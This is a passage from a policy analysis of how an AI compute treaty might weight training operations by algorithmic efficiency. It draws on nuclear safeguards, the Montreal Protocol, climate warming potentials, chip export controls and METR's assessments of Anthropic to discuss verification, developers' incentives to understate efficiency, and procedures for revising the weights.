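| Weight up to 15 tonnes | Platform scale | 0.07% |
| Uranium content of a pure compound | Chemical conversion and weighing | 0.07% |
| Enrichment above 20% | Mass spectrometer | 0.07% |
| Enrichment from 1% to 20% | Mass spectrometer | 0.14% |
| Uranium content of low-enriched powder or solution | Gamma-ray detector | 7–14% |

A small percentage error in enrichment roughly doubles in the effective kilogram figure, because the formula squares the enrichment. For reactor fuel pellets at 4%, the errors in weighing, sampling and analysis combine to about 0.34%, so a tonne of uranium in such pellets counts as 1.6 effective kilograms, give or take about 0.005. Scrap is much harder to measure, because one handful can differ from the next. For dirty scrap, the sampling error alone is about 10%.

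Inspectors do not have to trust the operator's instruments. The model agreement, which the NPT Briefing Book reprints, lets inspectors watch the operator take samples and calibrate equipment. They can also keep duplicate samples and use their own instruments. Laboratories calibrate against certified reference materials, so the obvious way to resolve a dispute about enrichment is to send another sample to another laboratory.

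A small measurement error can still matter at a large plant. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3% for the material balance of a uranium fuel plant. At the plant with an annual throughput of 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, that is 60 kg of uranium-235, not far below the significant quantity of 75 kg. Inspectors there also need seals and cameras, because measurement alone could miss a diversion of about that size. But the effective kilogram is used to set the plant's inspection ceiling, and an error of 0.3% makes no practical difference to that ceiling.

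### Counting the operations

For effective compute, an inspector can estimate the number of operations from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. It is always below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. In ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.1 × 10^25. An inspector who knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% could put the total between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the peak speed and all these totals would roughly double.

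Inspectors can calculate the upper bound with very little cooperation, by counting the chips, looking up their rated speed and assuming a utilisation of 1, which no developer can exceed. A developer who thinks the bound is unfairly high can open its logs to show a lower figure. Inspectors can also check the figure against the model's size and the amount of training data, because training an ordinary transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens would take about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which matches the hardware estimate at 40% utilisation.

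Nobody checks these totals in this way yet. Ansari found that the EU's law, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary arrangements had no independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report. Some methods are available now, though each has gaps:

- Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover developers who own their data centres.
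- Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster at work. They cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms.
- Software that classifies what chips are doing has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their work.

The best instrument would be a tamper-proof counter on the chip. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

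Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could start sooner, in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors check parts of the record by rerunning the declared work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Overall, they judge that this would be difficult, mainly because both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work.

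The share of the register that inspectors must check depends on the efficiency weight. The table uses the same data centre, with 21.6 million chip-hours in ninety days, and a trigger of 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP. It assumes a cheating operator could run the unexplained chips at full speed.

| Efficiency weight | Operations that reach the trigger | Chip-hours needed | Share of chip-hours inspectors must account for |
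|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 13.9 million | 36% |
| 9 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 million | 93% |
| 50 | 10^24 | 0.3 million | 99% |

An inspector who does not know the weight does not know how thorough the check on operations has to be. As training methods improve, the number of operations left unexplained has to shrink almost to zero.

All this applies only to data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and that between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. A hundred thousand chips like those in the example would complete 10^25 operations in about three days. Untraced chips are as much a problem for a raw limit as for a weighted one, so either kind of treaty would first need a census of chips.

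### What the weight would require

The efficiency weight is much harder to check, because no instrument can read it from a chip or a finished file. To measure it independently, an inspector would need:

- the model's architecture and the number format it uses;
- the training recipe, meaning the algorithm and its many settings;
- the training data, or at least enough access to confirm that it does not contain the test;
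- curves showing how well the reference method performs at different amounts of compute.

The treaty's own agency could produce and publish the reference curves. Everything else on the list belongs to the developer, and much of it gives the developer its lead. A rival who learned a better training recipe could use it the same week, whereas learning that a stock of uranium was enriched to 4% would not help anyone build a centrifuge. Governments would also want to keep recipes secret, because a leak would help other countries build the models that the treaty is meant to control.

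Even with full access, a small error in measuring loss would cause a large error in the compute figure, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If the part of the loss above its floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 1% increase in that part corresponds to about 18% less compute with the reference method, because 1/1.01^20 is about 0.82. By comparison, a 1% error in enrichment changes the number of effective kilograms by only 2%.

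### A licence before there is a model

A developer needs a licence before training begins, so the weight has to be forecast from small trial runs. The forecast might be accurate enough for a conventional transformer judged by its loss on general text. Small trials are weak evidence about a new architecture, because its weight may grow with the size of the run. They are also weak evidence about reasoning training and distillation, because the developer applies these to a model that does not exist when the licence is due.

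Licensing a run in stages would shorten the extrapolation. Inspectors could approve the first tenth of the operations, test a saved copy of the unfinished model, and recalculate the weight before approving the rest. For a change as large as that from the LSTM to the transformer, the weight would rise about 36-fold between a trial at 10^21 FLOP and a full run at 10^25, but only about 2.5-fold over the last tenfold increase in compute. An unfinished model usually does somewhat worse than one whose training was planned to stop at that point, so inspectors would have to add a margin. Training could continue up to the approved number of operations while they tested the copy.

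The agency could also correct the weight after the run, much as safeguards accounts allow a correction when someone measures a batch of uranium more accurately. The correction would show which developers had forecast badly, and repeated errors in the same direction would be grounds for suspicion. But it would not undo the training, and *The Closing Window* argues that once a dangerous model exists, it could be infeasible to prove to other states that its owner has deleted every copy. Correcting the weight afterwards therefore suits a duty to notify much better than a ban.

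### The incentive to look inefficient

Developers normally want people to think their methods are good, but under a weighted trigger they would benefit from appearing inefficient, because a lower weight would let them use more operations before the duty begins.

This temptation is stronger because a small change in the trial models' results changes the measured weight a lot. Run B used 10^25 operations and has a true weight of 9, so its weighted total of 9 × 10^25 is well above a trigger of 5 × 10^25. If the developer's trial models came out only 3% worse than its method could achieve, the measured weight would fall to just under 5 and the run would need no notice. This again assumes an exponent of −0.05. With the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern transformer, the trials would have to be 5% to 6% worse. Carelessly chosen settings could produce a gap of that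 size, so an inspector would find it hard to prove bad faith.

A trial shows that a method is at least as efficient as it was in that trial, but a poor result may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. Trials can therefore establish a minimum for the weight but not a maximum, and without a maximum a treaty cannot safely exempt a training run. An operator who wanted uranium to look less enriched would have to tamper with the sample or the instrument, which the agency's duplicate samples and seals make difficult.

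One remedy is to give every method a default weight that depends only on the date. An inspector would then need only the date and the operation count, and no developer would have to disclose its training methods. But like a limit on raw compute that falls over time, a default weight could miss a laboratory that was ahead of the others.

A treaty could instead presume a high weight unless the developer showed that its own was lower. Suppose the presumed weight is 20, so that a run of 10^25 operations counts as 2 × 10^26. A developer with a true weight of 4 could avoid the duty by proving it, since the run would then count as 4 × 10^25. A developer with a true weight of 15 would be above the trigger either way and would have no reason to show anyone its methods. This is a considerable advantage, because the laboratories with the most valuable secrets could keep them. The burden would fall on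 ordinary developers, who would have to disclose their methods or accept duties meant for more efficient developers. Evidence of inefficiency is also the easiest kind to fake, so the agency should accept it only after making its own measurements of the method.

That suggests using a trusted laboratory, like the one the IAEA has for nuclear samples at Seibersdorf in Austria. The laboratory would take the developer's code and data, repeat the trials, and release only the weight it calculated. This would need little computing. At 40% utilisation, 64 chips like those in the example could finish a trial of 10^21 FLOP in about eleven hours, and 640 could finish one of 10^23 FLOP in four and a half days. Staff could tune the settings themselves, which would expose a careless or deliberately poor trial by the developer, but they would need to be nearly as skilled as the developer's own researchers.

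Security is the harder part, because a building that held every leading laboratory's recipes would be an exceptional target for spies. For model testing, Scher and Thiergart describe chips that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. The same arrangement could protect a recipe, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

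It seems most workable to presume a high weight for everyone, have the laboratory measure it for developers who want a lower one, and correct it when the finished model is available. This would still depend on developers using the recipe they had submitted. Developers could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, and inspectors could later repeat a random part of the full run to check that it matched.

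### How safeguards protect commercial secrets

Nuclear companies also had trade secrets when governments negotiated the model agreement, which protects those secrets in several ways. Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not publish what it learns in a state or pass it to other governments, but it may give its board and staff what they need for safeguards, and it may publish summary lists of material if the states concerned agree.

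Paragraph 8 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs for its work. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors examine the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. Paragraph 9 lets a state reject an individual inspector, but repeated refusals that obstruct inspections can go to the board.

Paragraph 46 lets a state ask for a special accounting area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then measure the uranium that enters and leaves the area without learning how the equipment inside works.

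A compute treaty could copy the rules on publication almost word for word. Having inspectors read sensitive documents on site would work less well than it does in nuclear inspections, because some valuable training ideas fit in a sentence and are easier to memorise than a complete centrifuge design.

The closed accounting area is a more promising approach. Inspectors could count the operations that went into a trial run and test the small model that came out, without seeing the recipe. In a nuclear plant, this works because uranium does not disappear, so if less comes out than went in, somebody must explain the loss. Training has no such balance, so if a weak model comes out, the inspector cannot tell whether the method was poor or the developer held something back. A closed trial therefore gives only a minimum weight.

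### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest thing to a real test came in 2026, when the AI evaluation group METR tried to measure how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, or about 140 person-days. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. This was a third of the routine inspection that the nuclear agreement allows each year at the 500-tonne fuel plant. An international agency could spare this much staff time for the few developers at the frontier.

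METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. On that index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's models, or that the company may tune its models to the tests less than others do. A treaty agency would have the same difficulty interpreting its results, and a developer would prefer whichever interpretation gave the lower number.

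Outside readers cannot settle such questions because they cannot see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it described the important ones in general terms.

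The arrangement worked in that outsiders saw the secret material and published their highest-level conclusions, which is close to what INFCIRC/153 expects of the IAEA. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. A reader who doubts that inference has little to check it against. Rival governments would be in a similar position under a treaty unless their own experts served on the inspection team, which is what a developer's government would resist most.

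For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. If a treaty duty had begun at that threshold, full access would not have settled whether the duty applied.

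The assessment also matters for default weights, because a schedule fixed in advance relies on a steady pace of improvement. METR's index reflects added compute as well as better methods, so its result does not convert directly into an efficiency weight. For example, though, if methods had been improving threefold a year and the pace then doubled, the next year's gain would be ninefold (3 × 3), and by the end of that year the default weight would be a third of the true one. Over METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the yearly gain would be about 4-fold to 27-fold.

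## How the weights would be agreed and revised

An efficiency weight could be wrong by a factor of three within a year, so somebody must be able to change it after states have signed the treaty. The effective kilogram is little help in arranging this, because its definition has not changed since the IAEA's 1968 rulebook.

### What the IAEA's board can change

The definition is in Part II of the IAEA's model agreement. Under paragraph 23, both the agency and the state must agree to any amendment, even if the state has opted for a simplified procedure for Part II. Each state has its own agreement, so a new definition would need well over a hundred separate consents, and two definitions would be in use in the meantime. Suppose only some states accepted a rule that counted plutonium three times as heavily. For a 500 g shipment, a receiving state under the new rule would count 1.5 effective kilograms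 and have to give notice, while the sender, under the old rule, would count 0.5 and not have to give notice.

The model agreement gives the agency's board some powers that need no amendment, but none lets it tighten a limit against a state's will. The board can raise the exemption limits in paragraph 37 for all states alike, but it cannot lower them. The inspection ceilings in paragraph 80 can change only if the state agrees and the board finds the change reasonable. Under paragraph 112, if the board adds a material to the definition of nuclear material, the addition binds a state only once that state accepts it.

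The additional protocol's two annexes are easier to change. One lists nuclear-related activities that states must declare, and the other lists equipment whose export they must report. The board can amend both lists on the advice of a working group of experts open to all members, and a change takes effect four months later without each state's consent. States have therefore let the board extend what they must report, but have kept control over the limits.

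Fixed weights are tolerable for uranium because their errors stay the same from year to year. A fixed efficiency weight would fall further below the correct value as training methods improved, so more capable models would stay under the threshold. If training efficiency tripled each year, a weight left unchanged for a decade would be too low by a factor of about 59,000.

### Ozone-depleting gases

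The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the production and use of gases that destroy the ozone layer, has a weighted unit that its parties can revise. OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a UN fact sheet, defines a gas's ozone-depletion potential as the ozone loss it causes divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11, a refrigerant. A country's total for a group of gases is

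total = the sum of (tonnes of each gas × its ozone-depletion potential).

A hundred tonnes of HCFC-22, weighted at 0.055, and 50 tonnes of HCFC-141b, weighted at 0.11, make 5.5 + 5.5 = 11 weighted tonnes. Governments report plain tonnes, and the treaty's secretariat applies the weights. This suits any unit whose weights may change, because the secretariat can recalculate old figures without asking for new data.

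*Article 2*, the UN Environment Programme's current text of the control measures, sets out in paragraph 9 how the parties can revise a weight. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every party without ratification, normally six months after the UN circulates it. Adding a new gas is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

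The original voting rule, in the 1987 text as UNEP reproduces it, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the gases. This gave the largest users great power to block a change. A 1990 amendment replaced this test with the two separate majorities.

In December 1995 the parties used the procedure to lower the weight of methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, from 0.7 to 0.6 (UNEP, *Annex III*). The new weight took effect on 1 January 1997, almost thirteen months after the vote (United Nations, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1995).

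Changing methyl bromide's weight from 0.7 to 0.6 probably made little difference to how much of it anyone could use, because the limits were shares of each country's 1991 consumption and methyl bromide was the only substance in its group. A country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 had a baseline of 700 weighted tonnes under the old weight. A limit of 75% would be 525 weighted tonnes, or 750 plain tonnes. Under the new weight, the baseline would be 600 weighted tonnes and the limit 450, which is also 750 plain tonnes.

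A compute trigger would have no such cushion, because it is an absolute number. Tripling an efficiency weight would cut the limit on raw compute by two-thirds, so states would contest every revision much harder than the parties contested 0.7 or 0.6.

Scientists have continued to revise their estimates, but most of the weights in the treaty have not changed. The table compares the treaty's values with those in successive scientific assessments, as OzonAction lists them.

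| Gas | Treaty | 1998 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.034 |
| Halon 1301 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |

The treaty counts halon 1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, at about two thirds of its estimated effect, and carbon tetrachloride at about one and a half times its estimated effect. Such errors can distort choices within a group. Under the treaty's weights, a country that gives up a tonne of HCFC-141b can use two more tonnes of HCFC-22, but by the 2014 estimates, three tonnes of HCFC-22 would do the same damage as one tonne of HCFC-141b. The errors matter less as the limits approach zero, because zero tonnes of a gas count as zero at any weight.

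Methyl bromide shows an advantage of leaving a weight unchanged. If the parties had followed each assessment, they would have cut the weight to 0.37 and later raised it to 0.66. The value they kept, 0.6, was closer to the 2010 estimate than the 1998 estimate was. This is a good reason to wait when estimates vary around a fixed true value, but the true efficiency of training methods also changes.

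Another problem is that revising the reference changes the other weights. *Scientific Summary Chapter 5*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, explains that scientists raised their estimate of how long CFC-11, the reference gas, stays in the air from 45 years to 52. That raised the estimate of CFC-11's harm and so lowered the ozone-depletion potential of nearly every other gas. Compute weights would also change whenever the parties replaced the reference method. If the new method were ten times as efficient as the old one, every weight would fall by a factor of ten. The trigger would then have to fall from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 effective FLOP, or the raw limits would become ten times looser without a vote. The treaty should make that adjustment automatic.

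### Greenhouse gases and the choice of a horizon

Climate agreements put greenhouse gases on one scale through the global warming potential, which compares each gas with carbon dioxide over a chosen number of years, H:

potential = heat trapped over H years by 1 kg of the gas / heat trapped over H years by 1 kg of carbon dioxide.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used values from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, with H set at 100 years. The parties could revise them, but a revision applied only to commitment periods adopted afterwards. Methane therefore counted as 21 from 2008 to 2012, though the IPCC had raised its estimate to 25 in 2007. The parties used 25 for the next period, which began in 2013. The Paris Agreement's 2018 reporting rules require the 100-year values from the IPCC's 2013 report, which puts methane at 28, until the parties adopt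 a later set.

New measurements explain these changes, but they cannot settle the value of H. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down in about twelve years, so a shorter horizon makes it count for more. The 2013 report gives it 84 over 20 years. Consider a country that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and half a million tonnes of methane:

| Horizon | Methane's weight | Methane's contribution | Country's total |
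|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 28 | 14 million tonnes | 24 million tonnes |
| 20 years | 84 | 42 million tonnes | 52 million tonnes |

Supporters of a 20-year horizon want governments to slow warming in the next few decades, and cutting methane does that quickly. New York State uses this horizon in its 2019 climate law. Opponents worry that it would reward countries for cutting methane while they put off cutting carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. The IPCC has acknowledged that there is no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other horizons. The dispute is about which harms matter most, and countries with large cattle herds have a stake in it because a 20-year horizon gives more weight to the methane their cattle emit.

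An efficiency weight involves the same kind of choice, because a panel can measure how much compute a method saves on coding or on biology but cannot establish scientifically which of the two should matter for the treaty. The parties should therefore choose the test and the pass mark when they sign, and leave only the measurements to the panel.

Changing a weight can also make a legal product illegal. In 2014 the European Union banned the sale of certain gases and equipment based on warming potentials. EFCTC, an industry body, notes in its *2018 Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion Update on GWPs and Atmospheric Lifetimes* that the bans kept the IPCC's 2007 values although newer ones existed. From 2025, one ban covered small split air conditioners containing gases with a warming potential of 750 or more. HFC-32, a common refrigerant, had a value of 675 in the IPCC's 2007 report and 771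 in its 2021 report. If the EU had updated the values automatically, it would have outlawed equipment that manufacturers had designed to comply.

The Montreal Protocol now also uses warming potentials, because its Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended it to gases that warm the climate without harming the ozone layer. The amendment lets the parties adjust these weights as they adjust the ozone ones (UK government, 2024). They may need to, because the IPCC revises its estimates, and not all in the same direction. Between the 2007 and 2013 reports, the estimate for HCFC-142b fell from 2,310 to 1,980, while the estimate for HCFC-141b rose from 725 to 782 (EFCTC, 2020).

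### Three measures of computer speed

Export controls on computers are the closest parallel, because the technology they cover improves quickly. Governments have used three successive weighted measures since the early 1990s.

| Measure | What it counts | Weight | Example of a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite theoretical performance | Integer and floating-point operations per second | 1/3 + bits/96, with a discount for additional processors | US notification level raised from 85,000 to 190,000 million operations per second in 2002 |
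| Adjusted peak performance, from 2006 | 64-bit floating-point operations per second | 0.9 for vector processors, 0.3 for others | Control level raised from 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops in several steps |
| Total processing performance, from 2023 | Operations per second in the format that scores highest | Number of bits | US rules added a second test, based on chip area |

Composite theoretical performance counted 64-bit arithmetic at full weight and 32-bit arithmetic at two thirds. By the early 2000s ordinary processors scored so highly that governments had to keep raising the limits, and the measure did not distinguish supercomputers well from racks of office machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace it with adjusted peak performance, which favours vector processors. These apply one instruction to many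 numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers. A machine that performs 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second counts as 9 weighted teraflops with vector processors and 3 without.

This measure ignores the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that most AI training uses, so the United States adopted total processing performance for AI chips. Scher and colleagues use the same measure in their draft treaty and give the formula:

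total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bits

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. An Nvidia H100 performs 494.5 trillion steps per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs about twice as many steps, but each counts half as much, so the score hardly changes. The older A100 performs 156 trillion steps per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

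Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, equivalent to a combined score of 253,184. If only speed counted, someone could own 50 A100s without monitoring. But the proposal also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters. Sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s reach that limit, so the memory limit determines whether a cluster of these chips is monitored, regardless of its weighted score.

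The US government has also had to supplement its score. Its 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but a slower connection. In 2023 the government replaced the connection test with one for performance density, the score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400, but had very fast memory. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, citing its memory and connection speeds, but it allowed sales again that summer.

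A company with a large market at stake will design its product to exploit whatever the formula leaves out, and AI developers could do the same with an efficiency test. The US government was able to respond within about a year because it was changing its own rules for its exporters. The Wassenaar countries decide by consensus, which has been hard to reach since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several members have since introduced controls on their own.

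### A revision procedure for compute

The next table shows how much training methods could improve during the delays in these procedures. The first rate is the common estimate for pre-training, and the second assumes the pace of progress doubled.

| Procedure | Delay | Gain at 3× a year | Gain at 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the lists in the additional protocol, after the board's vote | 4 months | 1.4× | 2.1× |
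| Changing an ozone weight, at the normal minimum | 12 months | 3× | 9× |
| Methyl bromide, including the six months' notice | 19 months | 5.7× | 32× |
| Waiting for the next ozone assessment | 4 years | 81× | 6,561× |

Scientists assess the ozone layer every four years, and their next report is due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). A compute panel would have to report at least once a year, and its figures would have to take effect within a few months.

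In both the ozone and the climate agreements, scientists estimate the weights and governments adopt them. A compute treaty could instead let the panel's figure take effect unless the parties rejected it within, say, sixty days, so a deadlock would leave the new figure in force. Scher and colleagues chose a different arrangement for their limits on raw operations. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit at once if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so a laboratory whose government intended to veto a change would only have to wait thirty days for it to lapse.

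Fixed revision dates let developers plan, but a breakthrough just after a revision could leave the weight outdated until the next one. The panel could instead revise the weight whenever someone demonstrates a large gain, much as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for raw limits, but laboratories could then keep the old weight by hiding their best results. A yearly revision with the option of an emergency one seems better, provided the panel can inspect unpublished methods so that it doesn't depend on announcements.

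The treaty must also specify whether a new weight applies to a training run that has already started. Suppose a developer begins a run of 10^25 operations in December, when its weight is 4. The run counts as 4 × 10^25, below a trigger of 5 × 10^25. In January the weight rises to 9, and the run now counts as 9 × 10^25. If runs above the trigger only require notification, the developer can send a notice within a few weeks and continue training. If they are banned, stopping the run could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rule like Kyoto's, which applies new weights only to new commitments, would be fairer.

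If every existing run kept its old weight, developers would have a reason to start as many runs as possible before each revision and then extend them. The old weight should therefore apply only to the number of operations the developer declared at the start, and only for a limited period, such as six months. Inspectors would also need the power to stop such a run if it turned out to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body pause a run when monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

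A cap on each change would protect developers from sudden swings in expert opinion. Suppose the panel had used the estimate of threefold a year for two years, giving a weight of 9, and then accepted the sixtyfold estimate, which would give 3,600. A cap of threefold a year would limit the weight to 27, and the panel would have a year to find out whether the new estimate was right.

The cap would do harm if methods were really improving faster than it allowed. If they improved ninefold a year and the cap was threefold, the weight after two years would be 9 instead of 81, and a developer could train a model nine times above the intended trigger without incurring any duty. The parties could reduce this risk by allowing their governments, but not the panel alone, to exceed the cap by a vote.

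### What states would accept

People who favour fast revision can cite the effective kilogram as evidence that weights don't get revised when every state has to agree. A compute trigger that stayed the same for even five years would miss most of the models it was meant to catch. Governments have also accepted binding adjustments before. The 1995 meeting that changed methyl bromide's weight also set a timetable for developed countries to end most uses of the gas by 2010, and that decision needed no ratification either.

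But the methyl bromide decision was easier to accept than a compute limit would be. It exempted fumigation for quarantine and before shipping, and it allowed the parties to agree exceptions for critical agricultural uses. A government that believes its security depends on having the best AI would see halting a training run as a greater sacrifice than giving up a fumigant. It might also suspect that a panel including its rivals' experts would raise the weight just when its own laboratories were ahead.

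National law can be an obstacle too. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on methyl bromide exemptions was not law that American courts could enforce. The judges thought that treating it as law would raise serious constitutional doubts about handing legislative power to an international body. A panel that could tighten a compute limit every year would face the same objection, although the case did not involve a change of weight.

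States that cannot block a decision may disable the body that makes it. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, a ruling in a trade dispute stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States objected to how the organisation's appeals body used its powers and blocked the appointment of new judges. Since December 2019, the body has had too few judges to hear cases. A reversed vote on efficiency weights could end the same way if a major power decided that the panel had gone too far.

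The speed of revision should therefore depend on what the trigger does. For a duty to notify, the panel's figure could take effect automatically, since a mistake would mean only some paperwork for a developer. This resembles the additional protocol, under which the IAEA's board can extend the lists of what states must report. For a ban, Washington and Beijing would almost certainly insist on a veto. The parties could still avoid deadlock by writing a schedule into the treaty, under which the weight triples every year unless they agree on another figure. A veto would then leave the scheduled increase in place, and a legislature could see the whole commitment before it ratified. Over five years the weight would rise 243-fold, and a raw limit of 5 × 10^25 operations would fall to about 2 × 10^23.
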